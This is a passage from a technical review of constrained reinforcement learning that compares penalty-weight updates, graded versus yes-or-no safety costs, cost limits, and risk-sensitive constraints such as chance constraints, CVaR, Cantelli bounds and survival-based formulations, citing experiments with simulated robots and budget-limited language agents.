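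The rule for updating the penalty weight also causes swings in cost. The weight depends on the accumulated excess over past updates, so it lags behind the agent's current behaviour. Cost overshoots the limit before the weight is high enough, and the weight then stays high after cost has fallen. Stooke and colleagues show this cycle in a run with Safety Gym's four-legged robot and a limit of 200. Their remedy, PID control, also uses the current excess and how fast cost is changing. It reduced the swings in their experiments, but Spoor and colleagues found that it needed careful tuning and did not consistently outperform the simple rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a newer controller that reduced violations by up to 74%.

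The algorithm also affects how much of the allowance an agent uses. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, PPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards with large swings in cost, while P3O and PCPO had lower costs and lower rewards. When the limit is binding, the best policy uses the whole allowance, but a particular algorithm may not find that policy.

In some problems, no fixed multipliers are enough to teach the right behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. The multipliers are bonuses for visiting the regions. If the bonuses differ, the best policy never visits the region with the smaller one. If they are equal, visiting only one region scores at least as well as visiting both.

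Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by including the multipliers in the state the agent observes and updating them while it operates. When the agent neglects a region, the bonus for going there rises until the agent returns. They prove that an agent controlled this way meets its requirements in the long run. With a cost limit, the same method would let an agent become more careful after a run of unsafe steps. An agent that has no record of its past costs and can't observe the current multipliers cannot do this.

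### How sensitive is the outcome to the price?

Spoor and colleagues also measured what happens when the experimenter fixes the weight of the cost penalty in advance. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, running each combination ten times. Higher weights reduced both cost and return almost everywhere, but the weight that produced a cost of 25 varied from task to task, and results differed widely between runs at the same weight. In a task where the robot earns reward by circling, the weight that should have produced a cost of 25 produced 4.75.

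Other studies also had difficulty with fixed penalties. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that small fixed penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 led to many violations, while a learned penalty led to the fewest. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000, looking for one that reduced violations without clearly reducing the return. In a task where a car has to reach a goal, none did. These results support Ray and colleagues' argument that a designer cannot work out the right penalty in advance.

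Spoor and colleagues found that adjusting the penalty weight automatically matched the best fixed weight on two of four navigation tasks and beat it on the other two. But the experimenter still has to choose a starting weight and a step size. Ji and colleagues note that a high starting weight makes exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing its task. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that a larger step size can make performance dramatically worse, and recommends changing the weight much more slowly than the policy.

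The effect of the limit varies just as much between tasks. In the circling task, return falls steeply as cost drops below about 20, but allowing more cost above that level adds little return. In a button-pressing task, return rises with cost in nearly a straight line. For the hopper, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. A limit of 25 can therefore be strict in one task and lenient in another, and Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at several limits.

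The hopper's curve also shows that its agents had not found the best policies, because it flattens and then steepens again. Paternain and colleagues proved that each extra unit of allowance adds no more to the best return than the previous one did, so the curve for the best policies cannot steepen after flattening. A mixture of policies from the two ends of the hopper's curve would do better than the policies in the middle.

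### A limit of zero, or a line drawn further out

A designer could avoid many of these problems by setting the limit at zero. Since cost is never negative, an average of zero means no cost in any episode, apart from events with zero probability. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) point out in *AutoCost* that this is equivalent to requiring safety in every state. A zero limit therefore rules out the policy with the occasional disaster and both routes through the danger zone. It still gives no credit for staying well away from the point where cost begins, and it does nothing about harms that carry no cost.

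It also makes the problem harder to solve. Many of the theoretical guarantees, including the one that Paternain and colleagues prove, assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. This is Slater's condition, and no policy can meet it when the limit is zero. The condition also puts a ceiling on the price. If R* is the best return within the limit, and some safer policy has a return R_s and a cost C_s below d, then the right price is at most

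(R* − R_s) / (d − C_s)

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a version of this bound. If a zero-cost policy earns 10 less than the best policy, the penalty per unit of cost is at most 0.4 when the limit is 25 and at most 10 when the limit is 1. When the limit is zero, the formula gives no upper bound. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) shows that the constrained problem and the penalized one can be equivalent without Slater's condition in some settings, but it still relies on the condition to bound the penalty.

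When the limit d is zero, C − d is never negative, so the update rule can raise the penalty for accidents during training but never lower it. Every accident raises it permanently, and if it gets high enough, standing still may become the best policy.

In Safety Gym experiments by He et al., CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but still violated a limit of zero after training had settled. Lowering the limit to −1 stopped CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. He et al. blame yes-or-no costs for such failures, but their appendix gives a hazard cost that grows as the agent moves deeper into the hazard, so the experiment is better evidence about zero limits than about yes-or-no costs.

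Another option is to make the robot incur cost before it reaches the real danger, so that an agent moving along the edge of the cost zone is still at a safe distance. He and colleagues eliminated violations by adding a cost within a wide margin around the danger zones, but the agent earned much less reward than with a cost function they found by automated search. A margin also puts harmless space off limits and may close the gaps between danger zones. To set one by hand, the designer has to know the size of each danger zone and the robot's distance from it at every step, which He and colleagues consider unrealistic.

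If the cost is still yes-or-no and the limit is above zero, a margin can even make the problem of depth worse. A harmless step in the margin now has the same cost of 1 as a step at the centre of the danger zone, and the agent can still use its whole allowance at the centre. The method used by He and colleagues avoids this by adding the margin's cost to the original one.

The designer can also keep the threshold and train with a stricter limit than the one the agent has to meet. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that this can eliminate violations of the real limit, provided some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin. The loss of return depends on the task and can be large. In Safety-Gymnasium's goal task, Spoor and colleagues recorded a return of 22.8 with a limit of 25, which none of their methods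 stayed within, and 6.6 with a limit of 10.

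## What happens in experiments when the cost is graded or the limit is moved?

The calculations so far describe the best policy under a given cost and limit. Trained systems often fall short of that policy, so we need experiments to find out how much difference a graded cost makes in practice. The cleanest experiment is to train the same system twice, changing only the cost.

### A graded score against a collision signal

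Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, came close to this design with simulated robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They trained a second network, the safety critic, to estimate whether the robot could still stay safe after a given action. The algorithm trained the robot on task reward alone when the critic estimated that it could, and otherwise disregarded task reward and trained the robot towards actions that the critic scored as safer.

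The critic learns from a safety score for each camera frame, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. In the full method, a separate AI model rates several aspects of danger in each frame from 0 to 1. For TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, these are how near the obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings, adjusted to fit a record of which episodes were unsafe.

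For the comparison, Tayal and Nambi replaced this graded score with a collision signal, worth +1 when the robot was safe and −5 when it collided. They kept the critic's design and the switch between the two kinds of training the same. In the table below, success means the robot reached its goal without a safety violation, and cost is the average total per episode.

| Task | Success, collision signal | Success, graded score | Cost, collision signal | Cost, graded score |
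|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot (drive to a coloured ball) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav (reach a place indoors) | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch (find and pick up an object) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (move an arm past a cylinder) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that the collision signal made task performance collapse in three of the four tasks, but their results support this for only two. In the indoor navigation task, the difference in success between the collision and graded versions is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs of the graded version. In the fetching task, the robot trained on the collision signal succeeded more often than the one trained on the graded signal.

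The graded score did not reliably lower the cost either. With TurtleBot and the Franka arm, it raised the success rate by more than 70% but also raised the cost to two to three times its level under the collision signal. Tayal and Nambi argue that a collision signal gives no information away from the point of collision, so the critic flags too many situations as unsafe and the robot avoids space it could have used. This explanation fits the TurtleBot and Franka results but not the fetching task, where the collision signal led to more success and a higher cost.

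In the TurtleBot experiment, the graded score led to more episodes completed without any violation than the collision signal did, but its unsuccessful episodes were worse. A successful episode has no violations, so all the cost comes from the unsuccessful ones. With the graded score, 46% of episodes were unsuccessful, and their average cost was 15. With the collision signal, 69% were unsuccessful, but their average cost was only about 4. A designer who cared most about avoiding severe failures might prefer the collision signal.

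The experiment also cannot show whether grading made the violations milder, because Tayal and Nambi trained the robot on a graded score but evaluated it with a yes-or-no one. TurtleBot's reported cost is 1 for each step the robot spends within 0.6 metres of the obstacle and 0 otherwise.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from grading. The researchers tested the rating models on 160 selected positions, measuring how well each model separated safe frames from unsafe ones shortly before contact, where guessing would score 0.5. The main rating model scored 0.512 with the original five criteria and 0.608 after a larger model had suggested two more. A smaller rating model scored 0.500 and 0.550. Yet the robot trained with the smaller model had a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, close to the 0.54 and 6.90 with the main one. The test used difficult frames, and both models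 may rate ordinary ones well. But if accurate grading near the obstacle were the main reason for the graded score's advantage, the robot trained with the weaker model should have had a lower success rate.

The switch between reward and safety matters at least as much. When Tayal and Nambi kept the graded score but replaced the switch with a Lagrangian-style penalty, TurtleBot's success rate fell to 0.33 and its cost rose to 7.80. The success rate was almost the same with the collision signal and the switch, so the graded score helped only when training also used the switch.

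### A dense cost is not a graded cost

Unlike the collision signal, the graded score also changes before anything has gone wrong. Four of TurtleBot's five criteria describe danger ahead, and the fifth, contact, describes harm in progress. A cost is dense if it gives information at many steps, whether or not it is graded by severity, and sparse if it is zero until a single bad moment.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, studied density on its own. They trained agents from recorded episodes in which a monitor stops the run at the first unsafe step. The only cost is a 1 at that step, which gives no hint of which earlier actions led to it. Their method trains a network to forecast an episode's total cost from the steps so far, and then charges each step for the change it makes to the forecast:

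new cost at step t = forecast after step t − forecast after step t − 1

A correction at the last step makes the new costs add up to the recorded total. Suppose the forecasts over a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the monitor then stops the run. The original costs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The new costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the last includes the correction of 0.1.

Gelo and colleagues prove that this leaves the constrained problem unchanged. Each episode has the same total cost as before, so each policy has the same average cost. The same policies therefore meet the limit, the same one is best, and the Lagrangian has the same value for every policy and multiplier. The correction keeps the totals the same even when the forecasts are poor. The proof requires undiscounted totals, because discounting would give more weight to a cost moved to an earlier step.

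The proof also shows that a dense cost gives an agent no reason to prefer a scrape to a fatal crash. An episode that ends in either one has a total cost of 1, both before and after the redistribution. A graded cost would give the two episodes different totals, and so could change which policy is best.

Density still made a large practical difference. Gelo and colleagues tested the method on motorway driving and on a robot arm reaching for a target while avoiding a spherical danger zone. They generated 5,000 episodes for each task using agents trained to ignore safety, and mixed in episodes of random behaviour for the driving task. Redistributing the cost cut the rate of violations to about a fifth. In the driving task, the return was not statistically significantly lower than that of an agent trained on reward alone, but with only a few training runs per method, they could have missed a moderate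 loss.

Their maps of the learned costs suggest why it worked. With the sparse cost, the critic predicted almost no cost until the final moment, even when the car was dangerously close to another vehicle. With the redistributed cost, the prediction rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The redistributed cost grades the likelihood of a violation rather than the degree of harm, and the violation itself is still all or nothing. Gelo and colleagues list feedback on degrees of severity as future work. They also caution that the method picks up statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm.

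Some of ShieldVLA's advantage over the collision signal may have the same cause. To isolate the effect of severity, an experiment would have to give both versions equally early warning of a collision and vary only the penalty for how bad the collision was.

### How long a violation lasts

Another way to recover lost information is to keep the yes-or-no cost and look at how the unsafe steps are arranged. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, drew two paths through a forbidden zone with similar total costs. The longest unbroken run of unsafe steps was 8 on one path and 3 on the other. They argued that a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and that the agent learns more from the brief ones because they show it where the edge of the zone is.

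To compute their metric, EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps), they divide the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, keep the worst episode from each batch of training data, and average over batches. In their experiments, they calculated it separately for each third of training and used only the worst tenth of batches.

They tested it in Circle2D, a simple environment where an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the center of a circular forbidden zone. Episodes last at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. These are the results for three algorithms at the second-easiest level, Circle2D-1. SAC-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method that reuses stored experience.

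| Algorithm | Cost after training | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.32 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| CPO | 6.98 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.39 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

SAC-Lagrangian was the only one of the three to finish within the limit, but it had the longest violations at every stage of training. In a 50-step episode, an EMCC of 0.63 corresponds to about 31 unsafe steps in a row. If anything, the comparison favoured SAC-Lagrangian, because it collected only one episode per batch while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten, and the worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single one.

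EMCC can also distinguish algorithms that have the same cost rate, the measure that Ray and colleagues preferred for judging safety during training. At the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains the higher-cost episodes rather than the average, both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. After training, however, WCSAC's cost was 0.01 and CPO's was 8.28. The EMCC figures would matter to an engineer training a real robot, and the final cost to a customer buying the finished one.

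A low EMCC does not by itself show that an agent is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values in Circle2D-1 because it had learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden zone. Its violations were brief, but it repeated them in episode after episode and ended with nearly twice the permitted cost. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which reveals such cases. EMCC also does not measure how deep a violation goes. Eckel and colleagues used EMCC only to evaluate training and left its use as a training objective to future work.

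### One limit for every task

Moving the limit takes only a change to one number, which is much easier than designing a new cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses a limit of 20 for every task, where the usual limits range from 5 to 40, so its results directly test the effect of moving the limit. The table gives the results for PPO-Lagrangian in the five tasks whose limit changed.

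| Task | Usual limit | Cost, usual limit | Cost, limit 20 | Return, usual limit | Return, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 20.78 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.88 | 19.54 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 19.68 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 19.82 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 18.50 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

In the three speed-limit tasks, the cost limit of 20 was four times the usual limit. The robots broke the speed limit about four times as often, but their return rose by at most 7%. This is another case of agents using an allowance that brings them little. In the other two tasks, where a robot pushes a box or presses buttons, the same cost limit was much stricter than usual, and the return fell by 62% and 71%.

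The claim that the methods could not be told apart under this limit holds for returns in the pushing task, where three of the four scored between 1.77 and 1.90. Their costs differed, however, and one of the three far exceeded the limit, with a cost of 28.21. A limit that is too strict for the task hides differences in performance, but it can still show which algorithms exceed it.

### Changing the scale of the cost

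Rescaling a cost has the same effect as moving the limit, which becomes a practical problem when the cost is learned. The same paper trains cost models on labels that say which of two episodes is safer and whether each is safe overall. The experimenters generated these labels from the true costs to stand in for human judgments. The standard method for learning from comparisons orders episodes well but can get wrong how far apart their costs are.

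In the goal task, an agent trained with the standard method had an average learned cost of 0.12, just above the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 26.97, well over the true limit of 20. The paper's own method moves the learned cost of episodes labelled unsafe further above the limit, and it reduced the true cost to 18.50. The two cost models were almost equally accurate, at 85% and 87%. Doubling the size of the shift reduced the true cost again, to 16.49, with a small loss of return. A graded cost can therefore rank harms well and still produce an unsafe agent if its scale does not match the limit.

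Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) deliberately varied the scale of costs in *HASARD*, a Doom benchmark in which several tasks have graded costs. In *Precipice Plunge*, the agent must reach the bottom of a cave, and the cost is the health it loses in falls. A drop of up to 96 units does no damage, and each unit beyond that takes away a tenth of a health point. In *Remedy Rush*, where the agent collects health items, the cost is the number of harmful items it picks up.

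The test used a fixed penalty instead of a limit, and Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy tried four weights.

| Weight on cost | Remedy Rush, reward | Remedy Rush, cost | Precipice Plunge, reward | Precipice Plunge, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 609.65 | 408.35 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 441.61 | 399.14 |
| 1 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 196.93 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 203.46 | 1.20 |

In *Remedy Rush*, reward and cost fell together until the agent stopped collecting anything. In *Precipice Plunge*, multiplying the weight by five barely changed the cost, but then doubling it removed nearly all of the damage. The cave's layout probably explains why behaviour changed so abruptly even though the cost was finely graded. At this level the cave has a winding staircase, and heatmaps from other runs show that an agent that ignores cost leaps straight down, while one trained with a limit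 takes the stairs. There are few routes between these two.

Comparing rewards within the table is safer than comparing them with other results from the benchmark. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are higher in all six tasks than those of plain PPO in the benchmark's main results, although plain PPO ignores cost and should earn at least as much.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy also trained PPO-Lagrangian with higher and lower limits. The agent kept to each limit, and stricter limits led to lower rewards, though in some tasks the reward did not change in proportion to the limit. They also tried the benchmark's hard constraints, under which a violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. In five of the six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell to 1.15 or less, because the agent had become too cautious to do anything useful.

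*Precipice Plunge* was again the exception. PPO-Lagrangian learned to walk down and earned 194.4, while plain PPO jumped, ended its episode on landing and earned 38.4. Zero tolerance worked here because a safe route existed and the agent found it during training.

Tayal and Nambi found a case where a stricter threshold lowered the cost with almost no loss in the success rate. Their method normally switches to safety training when the critic's estimate falls below a set value, and they varied this value in a task where a simulated car steers around obstacles. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82, while the success rate rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.46. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and the success rate was 0.41. Success in their experiments generally requires an episode without violations, which may be why a little more caution did not reduce it.

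### Hard and gradual penalties for language agents

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared many more penalties than any of the robot experiments did. They trained language models to complete tasks within a budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), calls to other software, or steps. Exceeding such a budget wastes resources and harms nobody, but the training problem is the same as with a cost limit.

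The experiments tested two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly in AppWorld, where an agent carries out users' requests by writing code. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn. A completed task earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, and the eleven training objectives differ mostly in how they change this reward when the agent exceeds its budget.

| Penalty | Success just over budget | Success far over budget | Failure within budget | Failure over budget |
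|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exp-Mag | Just under 1 | Near 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Just under 1 | Much lower | 0 | Below 0 |

None of the penalties was best on every measure. Sigmoid-Gate, which grows with the size of the overspend, most often produced the highest rate of success within a given budget. Gate-Neg, which is the same for any overspend, generally produced the agents best at keeping to their budgets unaided. Similarly, in the TurtleBot and Franka experiments, success was higher under the graded signal and cost was lower under the yes-or-no one.

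Lamb and colleagues point out that a training run that goes over budget can still show the agent how to solve the task, which helps most when successes within the budget are rare. Gate and Gate-Neg discard this information, because a success that is one step over budget earns no more than a failure that is far over. Gate-Neg also rewards failing within the budget more than succeeding slightly outside it, which would explain why its agents comply so well. The differences between similar penalties are less certain, since Lamb and colleagues used a single random seed in each setting.

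Lamb and colleagues' agents could also adapt to a new limit without retraining, whereas the robots in the earlier experiments had to learn a new policy whenever the limit changed. Each agent trained on a range of budgets, and the improvement carried over to budgets it had not seen. The method also avoided a related problem with averages. If a training algorithm pools its constraint across all budgets, an agent can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying well under the generous ones, so their method learns a separate penalty for each budget.

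Whether a gradual penalty would suit harm depends on how bad it is to cross the limit at all. Sigmoid-Gate barely penalizes an agent for exceeding its budget very slightly, which is reasonable for tokens but would be a poor rule for an agent that might leak a customer's records, where even a small leak is serious. Another of the eleven penalties, Dual, combines a jump at the limit with a second penalty that grows beyond it. The size of the jump depends on how often the agent has been exceeding that budget, and each part can subtract at most 0.5. Dual was seldom the best penalty at any one budget, but on average it came closest to the best one.

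## Which other constraints take account of severity and rare disasters?

Even with a graded cost and a different limit, the constraint still applies to an average. Researchers have proposed several other constraints, and the two policies from the earlier averaging example show how these constraints differ. The steady policy spends 25 steps in a danger zone in every episode, while the erratic policy spends all 1,000 steps there in 2.5% of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 25 steps per episode, so a limit on the average does not distinguish them.

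*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving electric car. The designer wants the car to have a low chance of running out of charge on a highway, and a limit on expected cost cannot ensure that because it constrains only the average.

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

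A chance constraint limits how often an episode's total cost C may exceed a set amount ℓ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

With ℓ at 25 and ε at 2%, the steady policy passes and the erratic policy fails, because 2.5% of its episodes exceed 25. With ε at 5%, both pass. If the designer then lowers ℓ to 20, only the erratic policy passes, since the steady one exceeds 20 every time. The constraint also ignores how far an episode exceeds ℓ, so the erratic policy would get the same results if its bad episodes reached 26 instead of 1,000.

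A joint chance constraint limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. That probability is 100% for the steady policy and 2.5% for the erratic one, so the constraint ranks the erratic policy as safer. This ranking makes sense if the first contact does all the damage, as when a collision destroys the robot, but not if damage builds up over time.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reports that joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so most researchers approximate them or add assumptions. One approximation limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which is never less than the chance of at least one unsafe step. To guarantee a chance of at most 2.5%, it allows an average of at most 0.025 unsafe steps per episode. The erratic policy averages a thousand times that limit, although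 its actual chance is exactly 2.5%.

A more direct method needs a lot of data. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm keeps violations of such a constraint within a margin. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes. By their formula, a single policy update needs more than 80,000 episodes to keep the sampling error to one percentage point with 95% confidence, and the confidence falls with every further update. Fewer episodes may be enough in practice. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and both policies worked on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all of the proof's assumptions.

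### Averaging the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes. When α is 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The usual formula is

CVaR = the minimum over η of: η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α

The best η is the cost at the edge of the worst share, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

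The steady policy has a CVaR of 25 for every α. With α at 5%, half of the erratic policy's worst episodes cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing, so its CVaR is 500. The erratic policy exceeds a CVaR limit of 25 for any α below 1. CVaR also reflects the size of the disasters, since halving their cost would halve it. However, it cannot distinguish one enormous cost from several moderate ones if the mean over the worst share of episodes is the same.

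*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes a drawback of the standard method for optimising CVaR, which learns only from the worst share of episodes (α) and discards the rest. With α at 2%, a batch of 1,000 episodes supplies only 20. Because these are the episodes that went worst, the agent learns little from its successes, a problem known as "blindness to success".

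### The Cantelli approach

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce a chance constraint using only the mean and the spread of the cost. Suppose that an episode's total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality states that the chance of the total exceeding its mean by m or more is at most σ² / (σ² + m²), whatever the shape of the distribution. Setting m to ℓ − μ and requiring this bound to be at most ε gives

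(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ

Every policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint, but the condition rejects many other policies that the chance constraint would allow. The table shows the lowest cost limit that each policy could satisfy under each rule. For CVaR, ε is the share of episodes counted as the worst.

| Rule | Steady policy | Erratic policy, ε = 5% | Erratic policy, ε = 2% |
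|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance constraint | 25 | 0 | 1,000 |
| CVaR | 25 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cantelli | 25 | 706 | 1,118 |

With ε at 5%, the chance constraint makes the erratic policy look safer than the steady one, because it ignores the worst 5% of episodes, which include all the disasters. Cantelli's condition is the most conservative. In the last column it requires a limit above 1,000, the maximum possible cost of an episode, because the inequality does not use that maximum.

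Tangri and Calliess accept this caution because the mean and the spread are easier to estimate than the tail. An estimate is less noisy, relative to its size, when more episodes contribute to it. Under their assumptions, the relative variance over N episodes is proportional to 1/(pN) for a chance constraint, where p is the share of episodes that exceed the limit. It is proportional to 1/(εN) for CVaR, which uses the worst share ε, and to 1/(fN) for Cantelli's condition, where f is the share with any cost. If 90% of 1,000 episodes have some cost and ε is 2%, the Cantelli estimate uses about 900 episodes and the CVaR estimate uses 20. Lowering ε further reduces the number of episodes available for the CVaR estimate but doesn't affect the number used for the Cantelli estimate.

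The advantage disappears when costs are sparse. Only 2.5% of the erratic policy's episodes have any cost, so the Cantelli estimate uses 25 episodes in 1,000, barely more than CVaR's 20. Tangri and Calliess show that the two estimates use the same number of episodes once f is no larger than ε. The method therefore helps least with a disaster that comes without smaller costs beforehand. Assigning a cost to near misses would supply more data, but the designer would have to decide what counts as a near miss.

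In experiments, Tangri and Calliess set a target of at most 2% of episodes exceeding the cost limit and trained each method 30 times per task. Their Cantelli method met the target in every run with an ant-shaped robot on a battery budget, in 87% of runs on a version of Safety-Gymnasium's goal task, and in 87% of runs on a small grid with icy squares. A CVaR version of CPO met it in 0% of runs with the ant, 87% on the goal task and 53% on the grid. The Cantelli method's caution reduced its return, which was 4.0 on the goal task, compared with 6.4 for the CVaR method and 69.0 for plain PPO.

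A designer could avoid some of this caution by assuming that costs follow a bell curve, but the assumption can be badly wrong. For the trained ant-shaped robot, a bell curve with the same mean and spread predicted that about one episode in a billion would exceed the limit, but about two in a thousand did.

### Limits at every state and costs that grow past the line

A state-wise constraint applies at every step instead of to a total. If h(s) is a measure that is positive when state s is unsafe, the agent must keep

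h(s) ≤ 0 at every step

The agent also has to avoid states that are still safe but make a later violation unavoidable, as when a ship is heading for rocks too fast to turn away. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) describes the usual way to find these unrecoverable states. For each state, a network estimates the highest value that h would reach in future under the safest possible policy. If that value is above zero, no sequence of actions can prevent a violation.

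Both policies enter the danger zone and so fail this test, which gives no reason to prefer either. The test measures the worst moment, not how long the danger lasts. It also depends on an accurate estimate of which states are recoverable, and the agent may have no safe way to learn this by experiment. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore train on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. Their own method applies the same idea to a cost limit by ruling out actions whose expected future cost exceeds the remaining allowance.

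Wachi and colleagues also describe a rule between these two, which requires every episode's total to stay within the limit. At a limit of 25, the steady policy passes and the erratic one fails. Sauté, the algorithm with the lowest costs in the earlier table of percentiles, aims to meet this standard.

A hinge cost changes what the agent pays. If x is a measured quantity such as speed or depth, the cost is

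c = max(0, x − line)

A hinge cost is zero up to the line and then grows with the excess, as in CRAX's low-ceiling task. Applied at each step, it records severity, but a limit on its average does not detect rare disasters, because the steady and erratic policies have equal average hinge costs if they go equally deep into the zone. A designer can separate the two policies by applying the hinge to the episode's total cost, C. The average of max(0, C − 25) is 0 for the steady policy and about 24.4 for the erratic one. The hinge on each step requires a sensor that measures depth or speed, and a decision about how fast the cost should rise.

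None of the rules for totals can recover severity from an indicator cost. Spending 25 steps at the edge of the zone gives the same recorded total as spending 25 at the centre, as with the shallow and deep routes compared earlier, so these rules all treat the two alike. A state-wise constraint with a yes-or-no h rejects both and doesn't distinguish between them.

To capture both severity and rarity, a designer needs a graded cost and a rule that gives extra weight to the worst cases. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) combines them by applying a CVaR limit directly to a robot's speed. The measure averages the speeds at the fastest steps, so severe speeding counts for more than slight speeding. But it pools the steps of all episodes, so it does not show whether the fast steps were spread across episodes or all came from one disastrous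 episode.

### Treating a violation as a chance of ending the run

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on total cost suits fuel use or cumulative exposure but does not suit many constraint violations. For example, too much force on a simulated walker's joint is a sign that its gait is deteriorating, and a careful step elsewhere does not make up for it.

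The method treats each violation as a chance that the run ends. After a step with violation c, the probability of continuing is e^(−kc), where k controls the strictness. The simulation carries on, but later rewards are weighted by the probability of having survived, which is e^(−kG) if the violations so far add up to G. The constraint requires the average probability of survival at a random time to stay above a set level.

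With k at 0.01, the steady policy has a 78% chance of surviving a whole episode, while the erratic policy has a 97.5% chance. The survival measure therefore strongly favours the policy with the rare disasters. The erratic policy would score almost the same if each disaster had a cost of a million instead of a thousand, because a cost of a thousand already reduces the chance of survival to almost zero. Milosevic and colleagues prove more generally that the survival score can stay fixed while the average cost grows without bound.

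A violation-depth profile helps determine when a survival score can replace a limit on average cost. "Depth" here means the accumulated violation G, not distance into a zone. For each amount b, the profile Ω(b) is the expected time the agent spends with G at b or more, with later steps counting less. The average cost is proportional to the area under this curve. The survival score depends on the same area but weights each b by e^(−kb), so large accumulated violations hardly affect it.

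The two measures agree if the curve has the form

Ω(b) = e^(−b/τ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and τ is a single number that describes how slowly the curve falls. The average discounted cost is then τ, and the survival score is 1/(1 + kτ). Keeping the cost below d is the same as keeping survival above 1/(1 + kd).

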